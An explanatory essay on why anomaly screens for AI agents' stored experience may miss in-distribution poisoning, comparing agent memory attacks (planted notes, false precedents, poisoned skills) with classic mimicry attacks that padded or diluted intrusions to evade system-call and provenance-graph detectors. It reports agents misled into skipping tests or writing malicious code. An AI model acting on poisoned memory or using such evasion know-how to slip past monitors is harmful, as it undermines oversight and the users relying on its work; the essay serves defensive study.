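# Why anomaly screening of agent experience may fail against in-distribution poisoning

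## What is screened when an agent learns from experience, and what counts as an anomaly?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return. Many agents now keep information from each task and learn from it in later ones. This information is the agent's experience, and it may be a trajectory, a tool trace or a memory entry. A trajectory records one whole task, from the request through the agent's steps and observations to the outcome. A tool trace records only the agent's tool calls and their results. A memory entry is a stored note, fact or past example that the agent can look up later.

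An agent that learns this way will also learn from experience that an attacker has planted. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, note that the attacker needs only one successful write, because the agent retrieves the text in later sessions and treats it as trusted knowledge. An obvious defence is to filter out experience that looks unusual before the agent stores it. Security engineers long ago tried the same defence against computer intruders, and since 2002 attackers have responded with mimicry attacks, which are rewritten to produce only behaviour that the detector accepts as normal. Whether mimicry also works against agent memory depends a good deal on what the agent stores and what the filter measures.

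### Four ways to learn from the past

The simplest agents store past trajectories and copy from them. The Traj-Bootstrap algorithm in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) starts with a few human-written examples, or none. During training, it adds every trajectory marked as successful, and only those, to use as worked examples for new tasks. It discards failures because it is hard to tell which steps of a failed attempt were bad.

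Raw trajectories are long and noisy, so some agents reflect on them and write down rules instead. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent turns each finished task into short notes. A language model first judges whether the attempt succeeded, without a correct answer to compare against, and the agent then records strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On the next task, the agent searches for the most similar notes and adds them to its instructions. On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, which gives some idea of how much performance a designer would lose by switching memory off.

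Agents can also distil their experience into skills. A skill is a saved set of instructions that the agent loads whenever a matching task comes up. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which an analyser reads a batch of successful trajectories and an extractor writes a skill from the analyser's findings. Consolidation is the step in which an agent turns stored experience into general rules or skills, and it includes ReasoningBank's note-writing. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) treats skills, insights and workflow templates as products of the same operation, which compresses many traces into a small bank of memories. This is awkward for a defender because the compressed version may contain a rule not stated in any of the traces.

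Finally, developers can train the model's weights on the agent's experience. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on to the agent's weights (Qwen3-8B in the main experiments) on selected action traces. For each skill, the system then compares the retrained model without the skill's stored records to the original model with them. If the retrained model scores close enough to the original, and above a fixed floor, the system removes those records from retrieval, apart from a set allowance. This saves space and computation, but a bad lesson could remain in the weights, where text filters cannot inspect it, after the record that taught it is removed.

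### A note in a coding agent's memory

Coding agents that keep notes on the repository they work in are now ordinary products. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes itself notes about build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of them at the start of every session. GitHub's Copilot keeps similar notes, each with a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to supporting lines of code.

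Now suppose an attacker planted one of the notes and wrote in it that the tests have already run upstream for a certain class of changes, such as updates to library code copied in from another project. An agent that relies on the note skips the tests, and a broken or malicious change goes through.

The note's wording is ordinary. "Tests" appears in nearly any repository's notes. "Upstream" commonly means the project some code came from or an earlier stage of a build pipeline. People and agents use "already run" to report finished work, and developers routinely write conventions that apply to one class of changes. The note contains no command or web address. An identical note would be true and useful in many repositories, because running a slow test suite twice is wasteful. This one is harmful because nobody ran the tests, which is a fact about another machine rather than the note's wording.

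To guard against false notes, Copilot's agent checks the code a note cites before using the note. GitHub (2026) tested this safeguard by seeding repositories with adversarial notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. The agents found the contradictions in every test case. But a note about tests that ran elsewhere can cite the right folder and contradict nothing in it.

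The agent could also learn the same lesson from a past trajectory in which it merged such a change without testing it, from a skill with no testing step, or from training traces that contain no calls to the test suite.

### Who could plant it

Some attackers can write to the memory store directly. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this access and uses a trigger phrase that makes the agent retrieve the planted entries when it appears in a request. In MINJA, an attack from 2025, the attacker only sends queries as any user would, and the agent stores the results.

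The figures for MINJA also show why attack success rates need careful reading: each is the share of trials in which the attacker meets the goal set by the study, and that goal varies between studies. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports an injection success rate of 98.2% for MINJA, which counts entries that got into memory. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, reran the attack on a store of 1,000 entries and found that the planted entries were retrieved for 14% of the targeted queries. The two figures can both be right because the first measures injection and the second measures retrieval.

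An attacker may instead contribute trajectories. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker chooses which genuine, verified successes are used to form skills and may attach comments to them, but cannot change the agent's actions, its outputs or the verification results. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can only place text in web pages, documents, emails or tool results that the agent will read during its normal work. This outsider does not know which model the agent runs on or what its memory contains.

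The last two routes are the realistic ones for the coding agent. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot creates notes about a repository only in response to actions by users with write access to it, so strangers can't write notes by talking to the agent. But a maintainer may well ask the agent to review a stranger's pull request, and Copilot can draw notes even from pull requests that the maintainers closed without merging.

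### Where a screen can sit

A filter applied when memory is written checks each entry before the agent has used it. It has to cover several channels into long-term memory. Dash and colleagues found four: text that tells the agent to save something, a standing policy to keep whatever seems relevant, the summary an agent makes when its context window fills up, and the conversion of a finished task into a skill. They note that agents typically have no check between deciding to store something and storing it.

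At consolidation, a filter can examine many trajectories at once, along with the rule the agent is about to draw from them. This stops some attacks. When Zhang and colleagues ran two earlier attacks against two skill-forming pipelines, the pipelines rejected 24 of 36 attempts, and only 3 attempts produced the complete behaviour the attacker wanted.

A filter that runs at retrieval can also use the current task. Copilot's citation check runs at this point, and so does *DriftGuard* (2026), which estimates how much each retrieved memory contributes to a harmful change in the agent's behavior.

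A later audit reviews the store or the logs. Repository owners can read and delete Copilot's notes, and Copilot itself deletes notes that go unused for 28 days. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses a statistical audit that scores every record, flags those whose scores fall a set number of standard deviations below the average, and lets suspicion build up over repeated passes or fade. The detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) uses only the log of tool calls, much as older intrusion detectors used the log of a program's requests to the operating system.

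The filter's position matters because poison can spread from where the attacker put it. In *EVOMAL* (2026), coding agents running on six models read a planted skill, then wrote, stored and ran new malicious code of their own, and the effect persisted after the planted skills were removed. A filter that inspects only what outsiders submit would miss that code. This is also a reason to test over long stretches of work, as the *MemoryDojo* (2026) benchmark does by linking 5 to 60 task sessions that share one memory.

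### What an anomaly screen measures

A content screen is a filter that judges an entry by its text, such as a language model asked to audit the entry. An anomaly screen rejects experience that deviates from normal. To build one, a designer chooses features to measure, fits a model of their normal values, and sets a threshold for rejection. The screen then scores each new item by how far it departs from normal and rejects it if the score is above the threshold.

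Gowda's MEMSAD is a worked example for the moment of writing. The feature is an embedding $E$, here a list of 384 numbers that a small model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The score compares a candidate entry $c$ with the queries $q$ that users have recently sent, averaging its closest match and its mean similarity:

$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q}\cos(E(c),E(q)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}_{q}\cos(E(c),E(q))$$

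Gowda computed this score for 50 harmless entries, took their mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and had the screen reject any entry with

$$s(c) > \hat\mu + 2\hat\sigma.$$

This screen treats an entry as anomalous if it is *too relevant*, because a planted entry has to resemble the queries it is meant to answer, or the agent will never retrieve it. An attacker who makes the entry less similar to those queries to escape the screen also keeps the agent from retrieving it.

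Other screens define anomalies quite differently. *TrajAD* (2026) defines an anomaly as a mistake. Its detector is trained on correct trajectories paired with deliberately disturbed versions, and learns to find the faulty step so that the agent can go back to it. A planted trajectory that contains no mistake is not an anomaly under this definition.

Judging how well any of these filters works requires two numbers together. The detection rate is the share of poisoned items that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Dash and colleagues tested four defences built against malicious instructions in an agent's input. DataFilter flagged 23% of the poisoned inputs and 53% of the harmless ones, which is worse than flagging at random. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its judge, flagged 68% of the poisoned inputs and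 1% of the harmless ones. When poison is rare, even a 1% false positive rate can mean that more harmless inputs are flagged than poisoned ones.

### Normal to one screen, odd to another

In-distribution poisoning means planting harmful experience that looks normal in every feature the screen measures. The definition is relative to the screen. Gowda ran the same attacks against several filters, and the detection rates hardly resemble each other. (InjecMEM, in the last column, is an attack that needs a single interaction with the agent.)

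| Filter tested by Gowda | False positive rate | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD, similarity to recent queries | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Similarity to 16 fixed probe texts | 1% | 100% | 7% | 60% |
| Hand-written pattern rules | 10% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Each attack planted only 5 to 15 entries, so these rates are rough. Still, the first filter classified AgentPoison's entries as normal, while the second classified them as clearly anomalous. When Gowda changed MEMSAD's model of normal by recalibrating it on queries that contained the attack's trigger phrase, it caught all of the entries, even though the attack was the same.

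*DriftGuard* describes an agent that retrieves several memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks normal but causes the agent to send the payment to an address the attacker controls. A content filter flags the harmless memory. Removing each memory in turn and rerunning the task identifies the harmful one, but this requires one rerun per memory.

The planted note about upstream tests is a similar case. A filter that compares embeddings is unlikely to separate it from a genuine note about testing, but one that checked the note's claim against the build server's logs would find no such test run.

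Security researchers also distinguish evasion, in which an attacker gets one item past a detector without changing the detector, from poisoning, in which the attacker changes what a system learns. Whoever plants the note evades the screen in order to poison the agent. If the screen keeps updating what it treats as normal, an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, may be able to poison the screen too. For instance, Gowda's formal guarantee of detection no longer holds if a colluding user has shaped the query history.

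### Borrowed successes

Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false memories of past success in DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a documentation file containing code that, when the agent runs it, builds a memory store of 110 records. Of these, 100 describe sound working practice, and 10 recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, that are labeled as safe. Across 12 everyday requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were unsafe, although unsafe records made up less than a tenth of the store.

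That result concerns retrieval, and Srivastava and He do not report how often the agent then took a shortcut. They also wrote the 12 requests themselves. The attack assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documentation, and an attacker who can get code run that way has little need to poison its memory.

Dash and colleagues tested a similar idea without the code, and also measured its effect on later sessions. They placed an invented record of a successful task in material that the agent would read. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, stored the false precedent in 32% of cases, and HERMES, an agent that saves memories more readily, did so in 73%. Of the stored precedents, 12% on OpenClaw and 35% on HERMES influenced a later session. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B.

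Srivastava and He say that hiding planted records among many harmless ones prevents "trivial anomaly detection". They did not test this with a detector, and some of their planted records contain instructions to fetch and run remote scripts, which even a crude text filter might flag. The note about upstream tests contains no such instructions for a filter to flag.

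## How can an intrusion look like normal program behaviour?

An intrusion can get past a detector that monitors running programs much as the planted note about upstream tests would get past a text filter. By 2002, security researchers could state the problem precisely enough for a computer to search for attacks a given detector would accept.

### Runs of six system calls

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Each such request is a system call. An intruder who takes over a mail server also needs system calls to do most kinds of damage, so the log of calls is a sensible place to look for intrusions. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a detector based on this idea and loosely modelled on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The detector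 monitored only programs that run with administrator rights, because these can do the most damage and their behaviour is fairly stable.

The best-known version is a program called stide, which stores whole runs of calls, as Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) did in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. An operator first records the monitored program's system calls while it does ordinary work and nobody is attacking it. Stide stores every run of six consecutive calls in the recording. It then checks each run of six calls from the live program against the store and counts a mismatch if the run is not there. A single mismatch may be innocent, so the alarm depends on how many occur among recent runs, for example the last 20. The store holds only the names of the calls, not which file the program opened or what it wrote there.

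The 1996 detector stored pairs instead of whole runs. For each call, it listed the calls that had come one place later, two places later and so on, up to the end of the window. Forrest and colleagues give an example that looks three places ahead and learns from this trace:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit returns resource limits. If a new trace has open in fourth place instead of mmap, four pairs fail to match those seen in training, including read followed two places later by open. A trace of this length has 18 pairs to check, so the mismatch rate is 22%.

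Real attacks stood out less than that but were still detectable. Forrest and colleagues sent the mail server sendmail 112 specially written messages to learn its normal behaviour, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, the store held only about 1,500 pairs, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful intrusions into sendmail and a printing program then produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%, while normal sendmail traffic produced essentially none.

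The same paper lists attacks that the method would miss, such as logging in with somebody else's password, or stealing a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, since the program still makes its usual calls. But Forrest and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that a successful intruder would need to start a new process, and they expected the method to detect that.

### Six ways to avoid an alarm

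Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed detection from the attacker's point of view. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can predict most of its store, because system software of the same version and configuration behaves much the same on every machine. They also assumed that the attacker can take over the program without causing any unusual system calls. One common way to do this was a buffer overflow, in which overlong input overwrites part of a program's memory. The overwriting itself involves no system call.

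Wagner and Soto set out six ideas for evading detection. One is to avoid system calls altogether. For example, a hijacked web browser could leave out every headline about one political party, and a hijacked mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in some of the chief executive's messages. A detector that reads only system calls can't catch this, though Wagner and Soto thought the damage to the rest of the machine would usually be limited.

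The attacker can also keep control of the program, let it run as usual, and simulate the detector until the harmful calls would pass. That moment may never come, and the program may behave abnormally after the attacker makes the calls.

An impatient attacker can steer the program to a point where the detector will accept the malicious calls, or discard the program and issue the calls it would have made on the way there. The real program need not be able to produce the resulting trace, as long as the detector accepts it. Wagner and Soto named this the mimicry attack.

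The attacker can also alter the harmful calls themselves. Because the detector ignores arguments, the attacker can wait for the program to open any file and substitute the password file. The attacker can also pad the attack with no-ops, calls that don't affect whether it succeeds. Almost any system call becomes a no-op when it gets an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that does not exist. The call fails, but the detector still logs it as though it had worked. Wagner and Soto found only six Linux calls that an attacker could not reliably turn into no-ops, and they expected most of them to cause little trouble.

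Finally, the attacker can swap the attack for an equivalent one. Some system calls work just as well in a different order, and a program can read a file by mapping it into memory instead of using the read call. An attacker who can start a second process can also split the attack between the two, since most detectors monitored each process separately.

### When accepted traces and harmful traces overlap

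An attacker can combine these ideas in so many ways that nobody could try them all by hand. Wagner and Soto therefore turned the problem into a question about two sets of traces:

$$A = \{T : \text{the detector accepts trace } T \text{ without an alarm}\}$$

$$M = \{T : \text{trace } T \text{ does the attacker's work}\}$$

A mimicry attack is possible exactly when some trace belongs to both:

$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset.$$

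A small case shows how this can happen. Take a detector with a window of two calls and train it on a program that reads one file and then writes another:

open, read, close, open, write, close

The store now holds five pairs: open–read, read–close, close–open, open–write and write–close. Suppose an attacker has taken over the program and wants to read from one open file and write to another. The trace "read, write" raises an alarm because that pair is not in the store, so the attacker inserts two calls and runs "read, close, open, write". All three of its pairs are in the store, so the detector accepts it. The inserted close refers to a file that isn't open, and the inserted open names a file that doesn't exist. Both calls fail without affecting the attacker's read and write.

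The new trace is identical to calls two to five of the training trace, so even a longer window would not catch it. It differs from normal behaviour only in the call arguments and the error codes returned by the two failed calls, neither of which the detector stores.

With five pairs, anyone can find such a trace by eye. For a realistic store, Wagner and Soto represented both sets as finite automata, which are networks of states with an arrow for each permitted call. In the small case, the detector's state is just the latest call, and the attack's state is the number of necessary calls made so far. A search can track the two together. If the attacker gains control just after the program has opened a file, one possible path is

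$$(\text{open},0) \to (\text{read},1) \to (\text{close},1) \to (\text{open},1) \to (\text{write},2).$$

The path reaches 2 without an alarm, so the sets overlap. If the attack had needed a call that never occurred in training, such as the one that starts another program, no amount of padding would have avoided an alarm.

For a window of six, the detector's state is the last five calls, and any run missing from the store leads to an alarm state with no way out. On the attacker's side, let $m_1, \dots, m_n$ be the calls that do the work and $N$ the set of calls that can serve as no-ops. The padded attack is then any trace that fits the pattern

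$$N^* \, m_1 \, N^* \, m_2 \, N^* \cdots N^* \, m_n \, N^*,$$

where $N^*$ means any number of no-ops, including none. Standard algorithms combine the two automata and either find a trace in the overlap or prove that there is none. In Wagner and Soto's experiments the detector's automaton had a few thousand states and the attack's had about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second. If the detector tolerates a few mismatches, the search needs only a counter for them.

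Anyone who has the detector's store can compute $A$ exactly, but $M$ contains only the variants that somebody thought to write down. Any trace in both sets is one that the detector will accept. An empty intersection rules out only one family of attacks, and a slightly different plan might serve the attacker just as well.

### The file server experiment

Wagner and Soto chose pH as a real target because it was the only detector of this kind whose working source code they could obtain. Somayaji and Forrest built pH to run inside the Linux kernel and slow down suspect programs. When the last 128 calls include $m$ mismatches, pH delays the next call by a time proportional to $2^m$, so a burst of mismatches nearly stops the program.

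Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on hundreds of large downloads from wuftpd, a file transfer server. They then picked a published exploit "more or less at random" and confirmed that pH detected it in its original form. The exploit makes 15 system calls to gain administrator rights, escape the part of the file system to which the server is confined, and open an interactive command shell. Nine of the calls repeat the same step, and a single call can replace them. Wagner and Soto encoded this shortened attack and allowed no-ops at every point, but their search found no stealthy trace.

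After a few more runs, Wagner and Soto understood why the search had failed. No path through the store of normal behaviour led to three of the calls the attack used. One of the three created a directory, and the attack could use an existing directory instead. The other two only opened the shell, which an attacker who has decided in advance what to do doesn't need. Wagner and Soto therefore changed the goal slightly, to adding a secret administrator account to the password file, which takes eight calls. This time the search found a trace of about 135 calls, all but eight of them padding, that caused no mismatches. The work took them only a few hours with the search program.

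A more sensitive alarm could not have prevented this, because the trace contained no mismatches to count. Wagner and Soto verified the result by running the trace through stide, which is stricter than pH because it requires whole runs to match, so pH should accept the trace too. They also avoided starting the new process that Forrest and colleagues had expected to give intruders away, since the attacker could do serious harm without opening a shell.

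### Why six?

Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, had already found a different kind of gap in the same detector. Hofmeyr and colleagues had reported that windows shorter than six calls missed one of their recorded intrusions, and other researchers had adopted six without knowing where the number came from. Tan and Maxion explained the number with the minimal foreign sequence, their term for a run of calls that never occurred in training, although every shorter run inside it did.

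In training, the file-copying program above made the calls "close, open" and the calls "open, read", but never "close, open, read", because after closing the first file it always wrote to the second. A detector with a window of two accepts the three-call sequence, but one with a window of three counts a mismatch.

Tan and Maxion tested the idea on artificial data by inserting foreign sequences of 2 to 9 elements into a stream of a million elements. They ran stide with window lengths of 2 to 15. Stide detected a foreign sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence, and otherwise gave no response. They also ran a detector that estimates how probable each element is given the ones before it, and it detected the inserted sequences at every window length.

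Tan and Maxion then returned to the original recordings. In ten of the eleven sendmail intrusion traces they analysed, the shortest foreign sequence was two calls long. The eleventh contained only one foreign sequence, which was six calls long, so the famous number six came from a single recording. They were not sure that the attack had caused this sequence, since incomplete training data could also explain it.

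An attacker can exploit this, as Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) showed in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. They first worked out what the detector could not register, and then modified known attacks on traceroute, which shows the route that data takes across a network, and passwd, which changes passwords. The shortest foreign sequence in each modified attack was longer than stide's window, so stide no longer detected them.

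The paper appeared shortly before Wagner and Soto's, and they describe it as independent work whose results agree with their own. The two methods have different weaknesses. If the operator lengthens the window, the detector may catch an attack that still contains a long foreign sequence, but not one that copies a stretch of genuine behaviour, as in the small case.

### What a longer window costs

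A newer version of pH already used a window of nine calls, and Wagner and Soto did not test their trace against it. Lengthening the window increases false alarms. In *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, Inoue and Somayaji (2007) trained both forms of the detector on 21 days of activity from named, a server that translates internet names into addresses, and counted false alarms over the following 12 days.

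| Window length | False alarms per day, whole runs | False alarms per day, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 307 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.1 |

With whole runs and a window of 32, an administrator would have had more than one false alarm a minute. A detector that checks pairs raises far fewer because it accepts combinations that never occurred together in training, but this also gives an attacker more traces to choose from. With a window of six, the whole-run detector had learned 958 runs, while the pair detector would accept about 9.4 million. The pair detector's set $A$ was roughly ten thousand times larger, and a mimicry attack needs only one suitable trace in it.

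Inoue and Somayaji proposed a compromise in which the detector takes a long window but compares only a few randomly chosen positions. An attacker who doesn't know which positions are compared has to match the whole window. Using eight of 20 positions cut the whole-run detector's false alarms from 307 a day to about 4, and it still registered a similar number of anomalies on one known exploit. Inoue and Somayaji did not test it against a mimicry attack. They accept that no window stops an attack that imitates a full trace the program really produces, because every position would match.

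### From a stealthy trace to a working attack

Wagner and Soto found a trace that pH would accept, but they never turned it into a working exploit or ran it on a machine that pH protected. They tested one exploit on one server, under one operating system and with one detector. They concluded that the risk exists but that its size is unknown.

Somayaji had considered whether pH could be evaded in his doctoral thesis, a few months before Wagner and Soto's paper appeared. According to Wagner and Soto, he thought evasion might be possible in principle but difficult in practice. One possible obstacle was that each site trains its own detector. Forrest and colleagues had hoped that the differences between detectors would stop an attack that worked at one site from working everywhere. Wagner and Soto answered that an attacker could collect the stores of several similar machines and use only the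 runs common to all of them. This is plausible for standard server software, but they did not test how well it works, so their experiment can't settle the disagreement.

The assumption that an attacker can take control without being detected held up less well. An attack has two phases. In the first, the break-in, the attacker feeds the program malformed input while it is still running its own code. In the second, the attacker has control and chooses the system calls. Wagner and Soto's search started from the last five calls wuftpd made before the exploit took over, so it covered the transition between the phases but nothing earlier.

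Later experiments on four Linux programs showed that the break-in itself can raise anomalies. Even if everything after the break-in had matched normal behaviour, Stide would have recorded mismatches in about 3% of the runs in an attack on the file-sharing program Samba, 5% for traceroute, 16% for a later version of wuftpd and 25% for the backup tool restore. In the original wuftpd attack, nearly three quarters of the mismatches came from the break-in.

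An attacker can lower these percentages by making the second phase longer, but that does not help against pH, which delays calls according to the number of recent mismatches. At its default setting, the delay is $0.01 \times 2^m$ seconds per call, where $m$ is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls. Ten mismatches delay each call by about ten seconds, and thirty by about four months. In these experiments, the delays lasted days even when a search program had optimised the attacks to cause as few mismatches as possible.

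The detectors in these experiments had learned normal behaviour from only five to ten scenarios per program, so some of the mismatches may reflect limited training data. Wagner and Soto's claim that a buffer overflow makes no system calls of its own may also hold for some vulnerabilities that need only a short preparation. But an attacker who wants the break-in itself to be harder to detect has to find another vulnerability, or another way to exploit the same one, which is much harder than rewriting the system calls that come afterwards.

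## Did richer models of normal behaviour stop mimicry?

The padded attack on the file server worked because the detector did not record a system call's arguments or which part of the program made the call. Both gaps looked fixable, and researchers built detectors to close each one.

### Arguments and return addresses

Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003) modelled the arguments of system calls in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*. For each kind of call, their detector learns how long the text arguments usually are, which characters they contain, how they are structured, and whether they come from a small fixed set of values. A file server that opens a file with a strange name then stands out, even if the call comes at a normal point in the sequence. Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar (2006), in *Dataflow Anomaly Detection*, added relations between arguments, such as whether two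 calls refer to the same file. Such a rule could have caught the padding in the small file-copying example, where the inserted call tried to close a file that wasn't open.

In *A Practical Mimicry Attack Against Powerful System-Call Monitors*, Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson (2008) responded with an attack that leaves the program's usual system calls and their arguments unchanged. The injected code sits between the program and its input and output, and copies or changes the data passing through. An attacker can't open an administrator's command shell this way, but can collect passwords and card numbers. A detector would have to check the data itself to catch the attack.

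Other researchers recorded where each system call came from. When one function in a program calls another, the computer stores the address to return to afterwards on a stack. The stack therefore lists the chain of functions that led to a system call at the moment it is made. Injected code does not belong in that chain, so a detector that reads the stack should detect it.

Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much richer models helped. They trained detectors on millions of system calls from four web and file servers, then searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected way to add a secret administrator account to the password file. The task itself takes at most six calls. On one version of the Apache web server, the shortest undetected version took 28 calls when the detector checked return addresses and tracked one earlier state.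 When the detector tracked two or more earlier states, no undetected version existed.

Checking return addresses on the stack helps because a program can reach the same instruction by two routes. A detector that ignores these addresses merges the routes, so it accepts a trace that arrives by one and leaves by the other, which the real program could never produce. The check also had little overhead, adding less than 6% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. But Gao and colleagues assumed that training had covered all of a program's normal behaviour, and they did not count false alarms. False alarms can rise quickly when a detector becomes stricter, as had already happened with longer windows.

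Their search also assumed that an attacker could forge the return addresses, which earlier work had largely ruled out. The stack determines where the program goes next, so an attacker who fills it with legitimate addresses would seem to lose control after a single call. Gao and colleagues got around this by writing a false history onto the stack and arranging for one of the program's own instructions to restore the attacker's control after each call. They demonstrated the forgery on a small test program, against their own versions of two earlier detectors and a version of one of them written by its designers.

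Forged addresses take up a few kilobytes in some configurations, and the buffer that the attacker overflows may be too small to hold them, so the richer detector did stop some attacks. Gao and colleagues also proposed hiding the real addresses by loading the program and its libraries at random locations or by shuffling the order of their functions. They conceded that attack code already running inside the program could still search its memory for the addresses, but having to do so would make the attack more complicated and probably larger.

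Forging a stack still took a lot of skilled manual work. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, 2005) presented a tool that automated much of this work, so defenders could no longer rely on the attack being laborious. The tool analyses the target's compiled code and works out which values the attacker must place in memory so that the target's own instructions return control to the attacker after a system call.

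### From sequences to graphs

The next generation of detectors used provenance graphs instead of sequences. A provenance graph shows which processes, files and connections on a computer affected which others. These are its nodes, and the events that link them, such as a process reading a file, are its edges. Padding ought to be much less useful here than in a sequence, where a meaningless call is just one more entry, because the graph connects everything the attacker does back to the point where the attacker got in.

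In a red-team exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for example, a vulnerable Firefox browser connected to a malicious advertising server, which used a backdoor to place a program in the browser's memory. That program started a new process with administrator rights, which connected to the attacker's server. Firefox normally starts processes that read network settings and contact websites. Writing a program to disk and running it as administrator is unusual for Firefox, so the attack's part of the graph looks quite unlike the rest.

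In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues asked in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* whether an attacker could hide such a pattern by adding normal activity around it. In their setup, the attacker could only add events, and only in processes it already controlled, leaving every step of the original attack unchanged. It could read the system's logs to learn what normal activity looked like.

The opening lay in how the detectors compress a graph. A computer produces millions of edges, and no detector compares whole graphs directly. Goyal and colleagues describe a common procedure with three steps. The detector cuts the graph $G$ into small pieces, $N(G)$. It then encodes the pieces as one or more lists of numbers, $E(N(G))$, and measures their distance $F$ from the nearest encodings of harmless activity. It raises an alarm if

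$$F(E(N(G))) \ge \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold.

Cutting the graph into pieces discards most of the history that made graphs attractive. The detector Unicorn looks at most three steps away from any node, and another detector, ProvDetector, follows paths of at most ten steps. An attacker can start a chain of new processes longer than the detector's limit before imitating normal activity. Pieces cut from the far end of that chain contain no trace of the break-in and are identical to pieces from a harmless graph.

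### Outvoting, diluting and crowding out

The encoding step loses information too, in a different way for each detector.

StreamSpot first replaces names with types, so the file that holds a system's encrypted passwords becomes "file". It turns each piece of the graph into a list of 1,000 values, each +1 or −1, then adds the lists and keeps only the sign of each total. Each position in the final list is therefore a majority vote among the pieces, and an attacker who adds enough pieces of normal activity can outvote those from the attack. StreamSpot also ignores the order of events, so the attacker can add the normal pieces in any order.

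Unicorn counts how often each kind of piece occurs and compares the proportions with those seen in training. It updates the counts as the graph grows and checks that changes come in a familiar order. The attacker's answer is to add normal pieces in their normal proportions, matched to the stage the system has reached. Suppose the attack consists of $m$ pieces with the mixture $a$, normal activity has the mixture $p$, and the attacker adds $n$ pieces drawn from $p$. The new mixture is

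$$h = \frac{m\,a + n\,p}{m+n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h - p = \frac{m}{m+n}\,(a-p).$$

The difference from normal shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, however strange the attack is. In one of the two datasets, the attack graphs averaged about 28,000 edges, and Unicorn began to miss them after the attacker added about 40,000 edges. If pieces are roughly proportional to edges, the attack still made up about two fifths of the graph at that point.

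An attacker can evade ProvDetector by repeating a rare, harmless path. ProvDetector keeps only the 20 rarest paths in the graph, so common activity should have no effect on it, but during training it learned to accept rare paths that turned up repeatedly. In both datasets, Goyal and colleagues found a harmless path that was rarer than every path in the attack. Repeating it 18 times leaves room for only two attack paths among the 20, and ProvDetector needs three unfamiliar paths to raise an alarm.

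| Detector | Edges added to evade it, StreamSpot dataset | Edges added, DARPA exercise |
|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | from 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Counting events would not have exposed the attacker, even with this many added edges. Harmless graphs in the first dataset averaged 295,000 edges, so even the largest addition only made the attack about as big as ordinary browsing. In the DARPA data, 80,000 edges were less than 2% of the activity. StreamSpot's figure was high partly because the padding was clumsy, since 40,000 edges were enough when the attacker added pieces in their normal proportions.

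### A hundred recordings of one attack

Goyal and colleagues tested two more designs. The first, Pagoda, scores each path by its share of previously unseen events, so the attacker adds familiar events to the attack's paths and long harmless paths elsewhere. The second is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal graphs. It represents a whole graph as the average of its nodes, so adding normal-looking nodes pulls that average back towards normal. In all, the attacker evaded five detectors on more than 100 attack graphs, with a 100% success rate.

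The attacks varied much less than that figure suggests. One hundred of the graphs record the same attack, in which a malicious web page exploits Firefox, and another comes from the DARPA exercise. Still, the lack of variety matters less here than in most experiments, because the method never alters the attack and the dilution formula holds for any mixture $a$. A different attack would mainly change how much padding the attacker needs. Goyal and colleagues also had to rebuild ProvDetector and Pagoda themselves, and they used their own neural network, modelled on an existing system.

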